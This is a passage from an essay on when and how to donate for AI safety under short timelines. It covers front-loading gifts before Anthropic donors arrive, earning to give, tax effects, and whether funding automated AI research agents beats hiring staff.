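The two medians are too unreliable to show that people with long training ahead of them should lean towards giving. Taken literally, they imply that a two-year delay removes half of a worker's contribution but only a quarter of a donor's. But 80,000 Hours said it had "very low confidence" in the donation rates and warned against making major changes of plan because of either result. A group about to run out of money would rightly want a donation at once, even if the community as a whole could wait. Some respondents placed little value on the second hire because they had no use for two people with the same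 skills, which would push the 41% up. The responses also date from four years before ChatGPT.

### Giving before the new donors arrive

Jeff Kaufman gives a different reason for donating soon in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025). He argues that money will do much more good before Anthropic's employees can donate their shares than afterwards. Suppose that other donors will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and that he has $200,000 to give. He could give $100,000 each year or all $200,000 now. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year. If returns are logarithmic, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year.

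Early money can also prepare a charity to use later money, because programmes take time to expand. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before its largest funder arrived. He conceded that Anthropic might fail, its employees might have to wait years to sell their shares, or they might fund things he didn't care about. Anthropic has since gone public, seven months earlier than the median forecast on a prediction market when he wrote. Kaufman's argument therefore implies that the best time to give is the next few months, before employees can sell most of their shares.

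A forum commenter doubted that the value of donations would fall so steeply. Donors connected with effective altruism were giving about $900 million a year, so giving would have to reach $9 billion a year to rise tenfold. Large funders could also see the new money coming, so they should already have moved some of their spending forward, until an extra dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next. This objection is weaker for groups that large funders can't easily support, such as critics of the AI companies. But those groups may not receive much of the new money either, so their donors have less reason to give early.

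According to Kaufman's *Donations*, he and Julia Wise gave $400,000 in 2021, when he still worked at Google. In 2025 they gave $142,488, which was 81% of their income, and took $72,000 out of their ordinary savings to do it. Kaufman explains the 2025 decision in *Donating 80 while it still counts*. He expects savings to be mostly useless if AI goes very badly, and thinks the couple won't need them if it goes very well, because the world will be so rich. Their savings would improve their lives only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely.

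Few households could safely copy them. If they used savings to pay off their house, they would still have about $1 million, and they collect $4,800 a month in rent. They also kept contributing to retirement accounts throughout 2025, although Kaufman now thinks they should stop. Savings can also be given away only once. Kaufman expects the couple to have donated everything outside their retirement accounts by 2028, so if the decisive period lasts into the 2030s, their later donations will have to come from their salaries.

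### Investing first and giving later

In a fourth future, AI makes the owners of capital very rich and leaves most other people without work. Kaufman doubts that slightly larger savings would help much in that case. A military officer considering a £250,000-a-year job in finance takes the opposite view in the forum post *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* The officer argues that if wages are about to disappear, people have a few years left to acquire wealth. Someone who bought shares before the boom could later support many people who had nothing, when few of the rich wanted to. The officer would still choose a clear path into alignment or AI governance over earning to give.

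Commenters thought the plan came too late for AI safety, because if AI will replace white-collar workers by 2030, safety work needs the money before then. One of them also calculated that someone who started with £50,000, saved £110,000 a year for four years and earned 10% a year on it would have about £635,000. That would be enough to put them in roughly the top 8% in Britain, but not to make them unusually powerful.

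Tax makes it more expensive to save now and donate later. By the commenters' estimates, someone who earns £250,000 a year and lives on £45,000 could donate about £185,000 a year, because British donors get tax relief, but could save only about £110,000. At 10% annual growth, the savings would take five and a half years to reach £185,000, ignoring any tax relief on the later gift. If the decisive period has a 30% chance of ending each year, it has a 14% chance of lasting that long.

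If a donation would otherwise do as much good later as now, investing it does more good than giving it now only if the annual return exceeds h / (1 − h), where h is the yearly chance that the period ends. That threshold is 43% when h is 30%, and 4.6% when h is 4.4%. An ordinary stock-market return might therefore be enough on Ord's forecast. Shares in AI companies could do better, but they would probably rise most in the futures where AI advances fastest and least time remains to spend the proceeds. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shareholders would also be rich in those futures, so one more donor would add less.

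### If the well-paid job disappears

A donor's income may also end early. The blogger Celeste argued for earning to give on the grounds that only exceptional people achieve much through direct work. Her example was a diligent person earning $55,000 to $200,000 a year in a London technology job, who might hope to donate about $1 million over a lifetime. Nottingham replied that AI would do this person's job more cheaply in about two to six years, so they would donate under $100,000–300,000 in total.

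Nottingham added that incomes are as unequal as intellectual contributions, so earning to give makes sense mainly for people aiming at very large sums. She thought others should develop abilities that AI won't supply by default, such as good judgement and management. She also thought it better to create altruistic jobs than to take existing ones, for example by using an ordinary academic post to do important research. Celeste found that last idea and the argument about Anthropic's billions persuasive, but she wasn't convinced that a drastic transformation was coming soon. She also pointed out that the technology worker could fund careers in AI safety.

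On Nottingham's figures, the worker donates up to about $50,000 a year. Matching an average safety worker in a donor-funded post takes $200,000 a year when e is 0.5, so direct work reduces risk more if the person would be average at it. The ratio would be the same if both careers lasted 40 years. A deadline of two to six years limits total donations, but it shortens a safety career equally unless safety jobs outlast software jobs.

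### Buying AI work in place of staff

Whether safety jobs outlast others depends partly on how much safety research AI can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that they have far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them, so they built AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again without human help. The agents worked on how to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model to supervise it, a stand-in for people supervising AI cleverer than themselves. Their score is the share of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the fully capable strong model that the training closes.

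Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. AI agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At $200,000 to $470,000 a year for a researcher, the two people's time would have cost about $11,000 to $25,000, so the agents closed four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money.

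This is a favourable case for AI, because people chose the problem and a computer could score each attempt. The agents could therefore test one idea after another and know at once whether it had worked. Much safety research has no such score. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that all the experiments used small, freely available models and that the gains did not carry over to production.

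People disagree about how much AI speeds up research in general. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of up to twelvefold in October 2026. Tadepalli considers this implausible because, by his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts that into a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

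Even the OpenAI answer is large enough to matter to donors. It implies that six people with the latest models are worth ten with the older one. If a safety group spends $200,000 a year on each researcher and faces the same trade-off, it should be willing to pay up to $133,000 more per researcher each year for the better models. The whole experiment cost $18,000, a little more than the monthly computing budget reported for each of Anthropic's safety fellows.

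If donations can buy useful research without extra staff, the conversion rate of money rises. How this affects a safety worker depends on whether AI agents still need people to direct and check them. Suppose a researcher overseeing $300,000 of AI work a year achieves as much as four researchers do now, at a combined cost of $500,000 for the researcher and the AI work. If funders can find suitable supervisors for only a third of any extra money, e is one third for this combination, and a researcher who leaves would have to donate $1 million a year to make up for it. If the agents no longer need a supervisor, and $500,000 of computing achieves as much on its own, e is 1 and the break-even donation is zero.

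The first case seems closer to the present, since people still have to choose the problems and notice when a good score is misleading. It favours experienced researchers, who can judge such work, over beginners, who would have learned by running the experiments that agents now run. Graduates who start a four-year doctorate therefore risk finishing it after the decisive period has ended or after AI has learned the same skills.

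Cheaper AI research is also the best argument for saving some money. If a dollar bought ten times as much safety research in two years, waiting would be worth 4.9 times as much as giving today, even with a 30% chance each year that the money would come too late to help. But the newly rich donors could buy the same research, and the AI companies will have the strongest models first. A donor paying for AI work should therefore fund research on questions the companies have little reason to study, such as whether their own safety claims are true.
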